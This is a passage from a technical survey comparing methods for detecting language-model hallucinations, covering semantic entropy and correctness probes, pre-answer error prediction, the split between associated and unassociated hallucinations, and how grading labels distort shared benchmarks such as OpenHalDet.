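A replication on newer models produced less favorable results. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both probes read the last token before the answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
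| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA (medical exam questions) | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The semantic entropy probe did clearly worse than the correctness probe on two of the three datasets. But each probe was tested on the dataset it was trained on, so the results don't contradict the finding about transfer. Each test set had only about 150 questions. Combining the two probes gave an average of 0.82 on TriviaQA, about the same as semantic entropy, but without needing ten sampled answers. On the other two datasets, the combination was barely better than the better probe alone.

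### Why these probes miss repeated errors

A semantic entropy probe misses persistent errors, as semantic entropy itself does, because it is trained on semantic entropy labels. If a model always wrongly answers "Russia" to the time-zone question, the label is "low", the same as for a question that the model always answers correctly. Even if the hidden states for the two questions differ in a way that reveals the error, training penalizes the probe for using that difference. A correctness probe would get opposite labels for the two questions and could learn to separate them.

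Phillips and colleagues found many such cases with Qwen3 on TriviaQA. A large group of answers, some right and some wrong, had an entropy of zero. The correctness probe gave these answers a wide range of risk scores, often with higher scores for the wrong ones. For this model, the correctness probe (0.888) did better than semantic entropy (0.844).

The difference is larger on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, computed from five answers, and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. A semantic entropy probe trained on those entropies would learn from a target that barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

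The sampling temperature affects how many errors get the wrong label. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models hallucinated with certainty more often at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, so lower temperatures put more false answers in the low-entropy class.

### Labels from Wikipedia articles

*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIND, which also needs no human labels but doesn't base its labels on agreement between samples. MIND cuts a Wikipedia article off just before a randomly chosen name, such as a person's or place's, and the target model continues the text. If the continuation starts with the right name, it is labelled "not a hallucination". If the name doesn't appear in the first sentence, it is labelled "hallucination". A small neural network then learns to predict the label from the last token's hidden state at the last layer.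 It was right on 71% of 5,000 new continuations by Llama 2 13B Chat. MIND can in principle learn to detect persistent errors, because a wrong name counts as a hallucination however consistently the model produces it. But the labels measure agreement with the article rather than truth. If the article says that a chemist "moved to Cambridge" and the model writes that she "moved to England", the label is "hallucination" although both may be true. Published scores for MIND may come from a different training method. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026), for example, retrains the classifier on answers marked right or wrong.

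### Predicting errors before there is an answer

A semantic entropy probe that reads the last token of the question works before the model has answered. Other classifiers also run before the model answers, but they predict whether the answer will be right. They need correctness labels for training but don't need sampling when used. A system could use such a prediction to decline a question or look up the answer before generating anything.

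In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an extra output, called a head, to a language model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They made the labels by having the model answer each question 30 times at a temperature of 1. If 20 answers were right, the training set included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". The prediction that minimizes the loss on these 30 copies is 20/30, so the head learns to predict the share of samples that will be right. Training also changes the weights of the model itself, whereas training an ordinary probe leaves them fixed.

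The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers are right.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
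| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Unlike a semantic entropy probe, the head can learn from persistent errors, because a question that the model gets wrong all 30 times has a target of 0. But it transfers unevenly to new tasks, where its probabilities are often inaccurate. After training on trivia alone, the head gave low values to almost every LAMBADA question.

A "correct" label also doesn't always mean that the model knew the answer. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time if it picked at random, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans.

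In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) used a linear probe to separate "known" from "unknown" questions. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and reference answers from Chinese and English Wikipedia passages, and five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question five times. The researchers scored the answers for consistency, using measures such as word overlap with the reference answer. Answers above the 65th percentile counted as right and those below the 35th as wrong. A question was known if all five answers were right and unknown if all five were wrong. The best probes predicted this label from the last token of the question with more than 85% accuracy in most setups.

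This accuracy applies only to the clearest cases, because the rule leaves out every question with a mixed or middling result. If those questions made up half of the total, and the probe were right on 60% of them, its overall accuracy would be about 73%. The percentiles are also relative, so even if a model answered 90% of questions correctly, the lowest-scoring 35% of its answers would count as wrong.

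Ji and colleagues trained their classifier of hallucination risk on a much broader set of tasks, with more than 700 datasets in 15 categories. They used three automatic measures to compare Llama 2 7B's responses with reference texts. A response counted as good if an entailment classifier labeled it as following from the reference or source and both other measures were above their medians. It counted as bad if all three measures were unfavorable. Responses with mixed results got no label, so the labeled responses are again the clearer cases. Using the last token of the request, the classifier was right 84% of the time on average, and 83% on question answering.

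The classifiers were less accurate on datasets and tasks they weren't trained on. One trained on some question-answering datasets was right 73% of the time on other question-answering datasets and 65% of the time on translation. One trained on translation was right on only 37.5% of question-answering cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a probe using an idea similar to rewording. They treat the knowledge boundary as an unstable region, where small changes to the input can change the answer. During training they replace words or add random noise to the hidden states, and penalize the probe if its confidence rises as the disturbance grows. Their probe had a higher PR-AUC than an ordinary probe in 15 of 16 combinations of language model and dataset. The gain was 0.02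 to 0.08 on TriviaQA, but below 0.01 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The new probe also reads three layers through a small transformer network, so the disturbances may not explain the whole gain.

The theory has two stable regions, one where the model answers correctly and one where it consistently responds "I don't know". A persistent error fits neither region because the answer is stable but wrong. The probe may still detect some of these errors, since it is also trained on correctness labels.

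### The model's knowledge or the type of question

Seo and colleagues argue that predicting errors before the model answers is the better test of whether it can recognize gaps in its own knowledge, because a classifier given the answer can judge it as a reader would. A classifier given only the question can still rely on shortcuts, so they propose subtracting the score a predictor could reach from information about the question alone and attributing only the remainder to the model's self-knowledge.

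A result from Ji and colleagues suggests that the remainder may be small. When they predicted Llama 2's hallucinations from the hidden states of Mistral 7B instead of Llama 2's own, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on four tasks. On question answering, it fell from 82.6% to 81.0%. Most of the signal was evidently available from another model, although Ji and colleagues take the drop as evidence that a model's own hidden states work best. Both models may recognize the same hard questions or lack many of the same facts.

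Ji and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish 2020 news headlines, which Llama 2 had probably seen in training, from 2024 headlines. It was right 80% of the time. They matched the two groups for length and meaning, but a classifier might still recognize the period from the people and events in a headline, instead of detecting whether the model had been trained on the story.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, designed a test to avoid this problem. Its 784 questions include some about obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger), so the models don't know the answers to all the pre-cutoff questions. Qwen3 1.7B got two thirds of these obscure questions wrong but never declined to answer one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff,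 so the date seems to have prompted them.

Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only the question's text and descriptions such as its subject. For Qwen3, the hidden state predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately, which was within the variation between test splits. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, hidden states added 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. These gains were 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as Qwen3's on the same two datasets. One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The gain from using hidden states may therefore depend on the model's training as much as on the probe.

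The hidden state also adds predictive information in programming tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

The largest comparison for factual questions is by Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a probe even simpler than logistic regression. Let μ₁ be the average hidden state over questions that the model answers correctly and μ₀ the average over the others. The score of a new question with hidden state h is

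(h − μ) · w / |w|, with w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2.

It measures how far h lies from the midpoint towards the correctly answered questions. The rival classifier used an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model instead of the target model's hidden states. Both were trained on TriviaQA, and the table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Classifier on the question's text | Probe on hidden states |
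| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models, so a good score on the training dataset is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The probe did better for every model on birth years and cities, which is the strongest evidence here that hidden states contain something useful beyond the type of question. However, neither method could predict success on word problems.

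The probe's scores may mostly reflect how familiar the subject is to the model. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores were those of two famous people, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that the models answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores. This raises the AUROC because those replies counted as wrong, but admitting ignorance isn't hallucination. Familiarity is also a poor guide when a model gets a detail wrong about a well-known subject. Mistral 7B said that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882, and this was among the wrong answers that the probe rated most likely to be right.

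## An experiment on whether hidden states show truth or only recall

The probe's high score for A. A. Milne's wrong birth year would make sense if hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about him, rather than whether the result is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue for this view in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (October 2025, revised July 2026). They split wrong answers into two types and found that probes detect one type well and the other poorly.

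### Errors that come from a real association

A model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but the error isn't random, because text about Obama often mentions Chicago. The same association can also produce a true statement, such as that Obama taught law in Chicago. The paper's example of a true statement is that he studied in Chicago, but he studied elsewhere.

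Cheang and colleagues call an error like the wrong birthplace an associated hallucination, meaning a wrong answer that depends on what the model has learned about the subject. An unassociated hallucination is a wrong answer that hardly depends on the subject. For example, a model that has learned almost nothing about an obscure person might guess a common name for the person's father.

SAPLMA and similar probes assume that hidden states encode whether a statement is true. But a model may use the same recall process to produce a false statement that someone was born in Chicago and a true statement that the same person taught there. If hidden states reflect only that process, no probe can separate the two statements.

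### Sorting the errors by blocking attention

The dataset has 12,293 one-line prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each is an unfinished sentence about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed the prompts with greedy decoding. A program compared the name or date in each completion with the reference answer, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the cases that the program couldn't match.

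The next step measures how much each answer depends on the person named in the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it computes a later token's hidden state. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and checked how much the model's output probabilities changed. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, then

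JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), summed over the tokens in the vocabulary.

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If blocking lowers the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.19. If the probability falls only to 0.7, the divergence is 0.007.

A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated if it is below. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. It was right on 29% of the prompts, and 16% of its errors were associated.

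### Differences inside the model

Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers in several internal measurements. Compared with unassociated hallucinations, their hidden states for the person's name had larger values overall in the early layers, and attention then carried more information from the name to the last token.

By layer 25 of LLaMA's 32, the last token's hidden states varied widely between prompts for both correct answers and associated hallucinations. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.2, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. For unassociated hallucinations, the average was still about 0.5. This is probably because the hidden state becomes specific to the person when the model has information about them, and otherwise stays generic.

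The output probabilities followed the same pattern. Entropy was low for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but high for unassociated hallucinations, where many names were plausible.

Associated hallucinations were also more common for people whose Wikipedia pages get many views. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a related pattern across models of different sizes, where the ability to recognize a person or thing appears long before the ability to give reliable facts about it. But fame alone doesn't explain errors about well-known people. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists. The wrong answer was the more famous scientist in 61% of the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the errors, depending on the model and setup.

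The similarity between hidden states doesn't rule out a truth signal. A small component that separates true from false answers would hardly change the average similarity, so a trained probe is a better test.

### Detection and refusal by type of error

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes for the two types of error. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random selections. The methods in the last two rows use no hidden states.

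| What the detector reads | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states of the name's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
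| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every detector worked well on unassociated hallucinations, even a simple count of page views, so the probes may largely be detecting how well known the person is in those cases. On associated hallucinations, answer probability and page views were no better than guessing, and the best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.69. Agreement among sampled answers was also weaker on associated hallucinations, with an AUROC of about 0.62, compared with about 0.84 on unassociated ones.

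Changing the threshold doesn't help much either. At a threshold of 0.1, LLaMA's last-token probe caught 69.7% of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 41.7% of correct answers. At 0.9, it caught 43.3% and wrongly flagged 22.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that change would raise precision only from 63% to 65%.

An overall AUROC can hide this problem. When a test set contains both types of hallucination, a detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the two types, weighted by how common each type is. A detector that scored 0.69 on associated and 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations would score 0.89 on LLaMA's natural mix, but 0.81 if half of the hallucinations were associated.

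Including both types in the training data lowered the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations from about 0.9 to about 0.8, and associated ones remained harder to detect.

Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal training, which teaches a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. They trained LLaMA on 1,000 prompts of one error type paired with refusals, plus 1,000 prompts with their original correct answers. These are the shares of new prompts that the model then refused:

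| Training refusals | Unassociated | Associated | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | not given |

After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused questions that had led to associated ones no more often than questions it had answered correctly. If it refused at these rates across all 12,293 prompts, it would avoid most unassociated errors, and associated hallucinations would rise from 16% to 43% of the remaining errors. After training on associated hallucinations, the model refused only a third of the new questions that had led to them, which suggests that these hallucinations have little in common for the model to learn from.

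### How much follows from the definition?

Cheang and colleagues sort errors by blocking attention to the subject, then compare how the model processes the subject in each group. Some of the differences between groups follow from the sorting. If an answer barely changes when the model can't use the person's name, the model can't have drawn much information from the name. We would therefore expect unassociated hallucinations to show weak attention to the subject and generic hidden states, which make these errors easier to detect.

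The checks based on page views, answer sampling and refusal training don't involve blocking attention. All three separate unassociated hallucinations from correct answers much better than they separate associated hallucinations. The poor detection of associated hallucinations is also evidence against a strong truth signal in the hidden states, because the way the hallucinations were sorted wouldn't stop a probe from finding one.

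The cut applies only to wrong answers, though. A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination only if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, but a correct answer counts as recall whatever its divergence. Cheang and colleagues assume that correct answers depend on the subject, although some may be lucky guesses. Because of this mismatch, a probe could get some of its 0.69 by flagging answers that depend unusually strongly on the subject. A fairer test would compare associated hallucinations only with correct answers above the same cut.

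A score of 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so the claim that hidden states can't distinguish these errors from correct answers is too strong. But the remaining signal may not be about truth. If LLaMA's associated hallucinations were more common for spouses than for birth dates, a probe could raise its score by recognizing the type of question.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports such a baseline. A probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, with random weights, reached an AUROC of 0.625 on questions about company filings. The texts were much longer than Cheang and colleagues' prompts and offered more surface clues, so the figure doesn't apply directly to those prompts. Running the same control on them would show how much of the 0.69 comes from the prompt's wording.

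The probes also appear to use hidden states only from the prompt, before the model writes its answer. Orgad and colleagues often got better results by probing the last token of the exact answer, so these tests may underestimate what hidden states contain. Two thousand training examples may be too few to find a weak signal among the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

The evidence comes from two small models completing one-line prompts about people. The study doesn't cover long answers, commercial models or models that reason step by step. A reasoning model might recall that Obama lived in Chicago and then check whether he was born there, which could make its hidden states differ from those of the models tested.

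### HACK and errors despite knowledge

An answer can rest on a real association whether or not the model could have answered correctly. *HACK* sorts errors by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. Simhi and colleagues put each question six times to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six replies were right, and as not knowing it if none were. They left out the questions that fell in between, which made up fewer than 6%.

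They then asked the models the known questions with different prompts. Llama 3.1 8B originally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. The models got 4% to 6% of the known questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions, depending on the model and the style of prompt. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may explain part of the change.

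To check their categories, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations as it runs. It replaces an activation E with E + α(F − H), where F is the average activation for correct answers, H is the average for hallucinations, and α sets the strength. Steering can't supply a fact the model lacks. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones.

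The gap supports the distinction, although steering didn't correct most errors of either kind. Six wrong answers also don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, as Gekhman and colleagues showed with 1,000 samples.

HACK measures certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, or by semantic entropy. High-certainty errors made up between 9% and 43% of errors on questions whose answers the model knew, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors did.

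Simhi and colleagues used several methods to decide when a model should withhold its answer. The methods based on certainty worked well on average but missed many of the high-certainty errors. A linear probe caught high-certainty errors nearly as often as it caught hallucinations in general. Raising the share of high-certainty errors in the training data to 65% improved the results slightly.

All of these errors on known questions came from deliberate changes to the prompt. Simhi and colleagues list this as a main limitation, because errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

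### Where the two schemes disagree

Both schemes include errors that a model makes with little sign of doubt, and both studies found that output-based uncertainty measures often miss these errors. But a model's answer can depend on the subject even when the model doesn't know the right answer. The table applies both schemes to three cases, assuming that blocking Obama's name would change the first two answers enough to pass the cutoff.

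| Wrong answer | Cheang and colleagues | HACK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obama was born in "Chicago", from a model that names Honolulu six times out of six under a plain prompt | associated | knowledge present |
| Obama was born in "Chicago", from a model that names Chicago every time | associated | knowledge absent |
| A different common name each time for an obscure person's father | unassociated | knowledge absent |

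The middle row is a persistent error. HACK's knowledge axis groups it with the random names, and only HACK's certainty axis separates them. Cheang and colleagues' scheme groups it with the first row, although steering or rewording is more likely to help in the first row than in the middle one.

This difference may explain why the studies reach different conclusions about probes. A model that has the right answer may keep a trace of it in its hidden states while writing the wrong one, and a probe could detect that conflict. If the model has learned only the false association, there may be no conflict to detect. Blocking attention for HACK's errors on known questions would help test this explanation. If most of these errors were associated and a probe still detected them, Cheang and colleagues' conclusion would apply mainly to errors where the model lacks the right answer.

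The answer also depends on how researchers test for knowledge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count a wrong answer as a "semantic illusion" if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the wrong answer a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues instead use that word for arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample.

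Under the rule, a lucky guess can count as knowledge. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of 30 rewordings would be right at least once 79% of the time, if its guesses were independent. HACK's test is much stricter, since it requires six right answers out of six.

After evaluating 14 methods for handling hallucinations, Kim, Gal and colleagues conclude that errors that persist however the question is reworded are a blind spot, but that hidden states contain more information about them than the output does. This is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' results for associated hallucinations with LLaMA, where the best probe scored 0.69 and answer probability scored 0.49.

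Wang also found that probes can detect some errors that a model repeats consistently. In tests of three models on FinQA, 15% to 23% of the answers that a model gave in all eight new samples were wrong. Probes detected these errors with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output-based score. However, the models were given the relevant filing, and the probes' advantage was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether probes can detect errors that come from false associations learned in training.

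A probe may also use different evidence for different answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trained probes on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, but others stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question, so those must have relied on the answer itself. Predictions that depended on the question were more common for well-known subjects, and the models answered those questions correctly more often.

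Part of that pattern could be automatic. If blocking the question mostly pushes predictions towards "wrong", most of the predictions that change will have started as "right", and answers predicted to be right are more often correct.

Luo and colleagues then adjusted how strongly the answer attended to the question, depending on which kind of evidence the probe was likely to use. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. An ordinary probe therefore seems to miss some of the evidence in hidden states. These scores combine all types of error, so the gain could come entirely from unassociated hallucinations, which ordinary probes already detect well.

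## How the detectors compare on shared benchmarks

The papers that introduced these detectors used different models, questions and grading methods, so their scores are hard to compare. For example, SAC3-Q's AUROC of 0.81 in one paper does not show that it is better than semantic entropy, which scored 0.79 in another. A shared benchmark tests many detectors on the same answers with the same labels, but its results still depend on whether those labels are correct.

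### Grading answers by word overlap

With thousands of answers to grade, researchers usually have a program compare each one with a reference answer. Many use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that was designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. If that sequence has L words, the answer has m and the reference has n, then

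ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n).

A common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if this score is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how the rule fails. In one, the reference is "1813" and the model's answer is a correct 12-word sentence ending in that year. They share one word, so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the answer counts as a hallucination. In another, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". The score is 2/4, or 0.5, so the wrong answer counts as correct.

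When the reference is a single word, no answer of six or more words can reach 0.3, however accurate it is, so the labels depend heavily on answer length. Mistral 7B often wrote long answers, and the rule counted only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as right. GPT-4o-mini, which compared the meaning of each answer with the reference, counted 39.0% as right.

Three people also graded 200 of these answers. GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE both found 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong, but GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.736 and ROUGE's was 0.401. The researchers deliberately picked cases where the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't describe typical answers. Their appendix implies that the methods disagreed on all 200, which can't be right, because exactly one method would then have caught each wrong answer and the two percentages would add up to 100%.

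The table shows how the choice of labels changes the results. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and each AUROC is an average over the three datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer is per token. EigenScore, a white-box detector, measures how widely the hidden states of ten sampled answers spread.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, GPT-4o-mini labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, GPT-4o-mini labels |
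| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length beat every detector for both models with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy came first for both with the better labels. Apart from answer length, the largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower score; dividing by the higher one gives 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. For Llama, semantic entropy and perplexity didn't drop on average, so scores fell much more for some models than for others.

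GPT-4o-mini's labels contain errors too, but random errors have a different effect. Let a be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and b the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, a detector with a true AUROC of A gets a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

With label error rates of a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.80. Random label errors therefore make all detectors look worse but don't change their order. ROUGE's errors, however, depend on answer length, so they favor any detector whose score also depends on length. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, which explains why EigenScore lost so much when the labels changed.

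### Answer length as a baseline

Answer length predicts some errors even with good labels, because the models' wrong answers tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues compared three measures: the length of one answer, the average length of ten samples, and the variation in length among those samples. They also put five worked examples in the prompt, which made the format of the answers closer to that of the reference answers.

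In this setting the best length measure did better than EigenScore for both models and came close to semantic entropy, with 0.751 against 0.773 for Llama and 0.713 against 0.732 for Mistral. But the best measure for Llama, variation in length, scored only 0.610 for Mistral, so a user without labelled answers wouldn't know which measure to choose. Semantic entropy was ahead of all three length measures on average for both models, with or without the worked examples, so it detects more than length.

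Another weakness of these figures is that they count refusals as hallucinations. Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included worked examples. These refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as hallucinations, so a detector could raise its AUROC by recognizing refusals, which users can already see for themselves.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

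*OpenHalDet* avoids both problems. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, using the acceptable answers and, where the dataset has them, known wrong ones. The benchmark leaves out the abstentions. The researchers ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models. Every detector scored the same responses, and those that compare samples used the same five samples, drawn at a temperature of 1.

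The table gives average AUROCs over the eight question-answering datasets. PRISM adds a prompt about truthfulness, then applies a probe to the model's hidden states. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, much as P(True) does.

| Detector | Trained on labelled answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | yes | 0.820 | 0.737 |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.810 | 0.809 |
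| Semantic entropy probe | yes | 0.810 | 0.648 |
| MIND | yes | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | no | 0.737 | 0.626 |
| Self-evaluation | no | 0.716 | 0.769 |
| Confidence stated by the model | no | 0.685 | 0.619 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.625 | 0.590 |

Probes lead for both models, but the best untrained detector is perplexity for Llama and self-evaluation for Qwen. The leading probe is ahead of it by only 0.06 for Llama and 0.04 for Qwen. Over all 17 datasets, which include mathematics, programming and summaries, SAPLMA had the highest average for these two models, and MIND had the highest for the other two, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 14B.

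Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee a good score. CCS, a white-box method that looks for a direction in the hidden states without labels, averaged 0.555 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, well below SelfCheckGPT, which uses only text.

Some of the scores come from very few answers. For Qwen3 8B, every HotpotQA score is a multiple of 1/128. This would happen if there were only 64 pairs of right and wrong answers, with a tie counting as half a pair. The test set could have been as small as eight right and eight wrong answers. Self-evaluation scored 0.969 on HotpotQA and MIND scored 0.578. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation's average falls from 0.769 to 0.740 and MIND's rises from 0.754 to 0.779, which puts MIND ahead.

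### What the probes saw in training

OpenHalDet splits each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so a probe tested on TriviaQA has trained on other TriviaQA answers from the same model. The test set for Llama 3.2 3B has 1,964 TriviaQA answers, which means its probes trained on about 5,900. Semantic entropy and perplexity used no labels.

This is a reasonable test for a company that can grade thousands of answers to the kind of questions its users ask, but it doesn't show how a probe would do on other kinds of questions. In Yao and colleagues' tests, SAPLMA lost about 0.2 when trained only on other datasets. Half that drop would put it behind perplexity in the Llama column above.

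The benchmark's cost comparison used Llama 3.2 3B and at most 100 answers from each of four datasets, with about 60 for training and 20 for testing. Compared with the full benchmark's results on the same datasets, the average score of the SAPLMA probe fell from 0.725 to 0.583 and that of the MIND probe from 0.725 to 0.629. Perplexity, which needs no training, rose from 0.673 to 0.773. Averages from so few test answers are very noisy, but 60 labelled answers are probably too few to train these probes.

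The results on TruthfulQA are encouraging for probes, since Ganesh and colleagues found that errors on that dataset mostly persist when the prompt changes. Across the four main models, SAPLMA scored 0.75 to 0.86, semantic entropy 0.54 to 0.60 and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT about 0.67. But SAPLMA had again trained on other TruthfulQA answers, so it may have learned what a misconception looks like in this dataset, or that careful, qualified answers are usually right. The test set is also small. For Llama 3.2 3B, it had 154 answers, and the 95% interval for SAPLMA's score was 0.68 to 0.82.

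### How can the entropy probe beat semantic entropy?

Kossen and colleagues trained their probe to predict semantic entropy, and it did worse than semantic entropy itself. In OpenHalDet the probe did better, scoring 0.810 against 0.625 for semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained to approximate semantic entropy would not normally beat it by so much.

According to OpenHalDet's appendix, its "semantic entropy probe" is a logistic regression trained on whether answers are correct. Its training doesn't use semantic entropy values, contrary to one of the paper's overview tables. It is therefore a correctness probe like SAPLMA, and its score doesn't measure how well the method proposed by Kossen and colleagues works.

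Semantic entropy also did unusually badly in OpenHalDet. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.709 there, compared with 0.832 in Janiak and colleagues' test without worked examples. They asked for answers that were as brief as possible and drew ten samples, while OpenHalDet drew five. OpenHalDet doesn't appear to ask for brief answers to open questions, and it judges entailment with a small NLI classifier, which is likely to treat long answers that agree as having different meanings.

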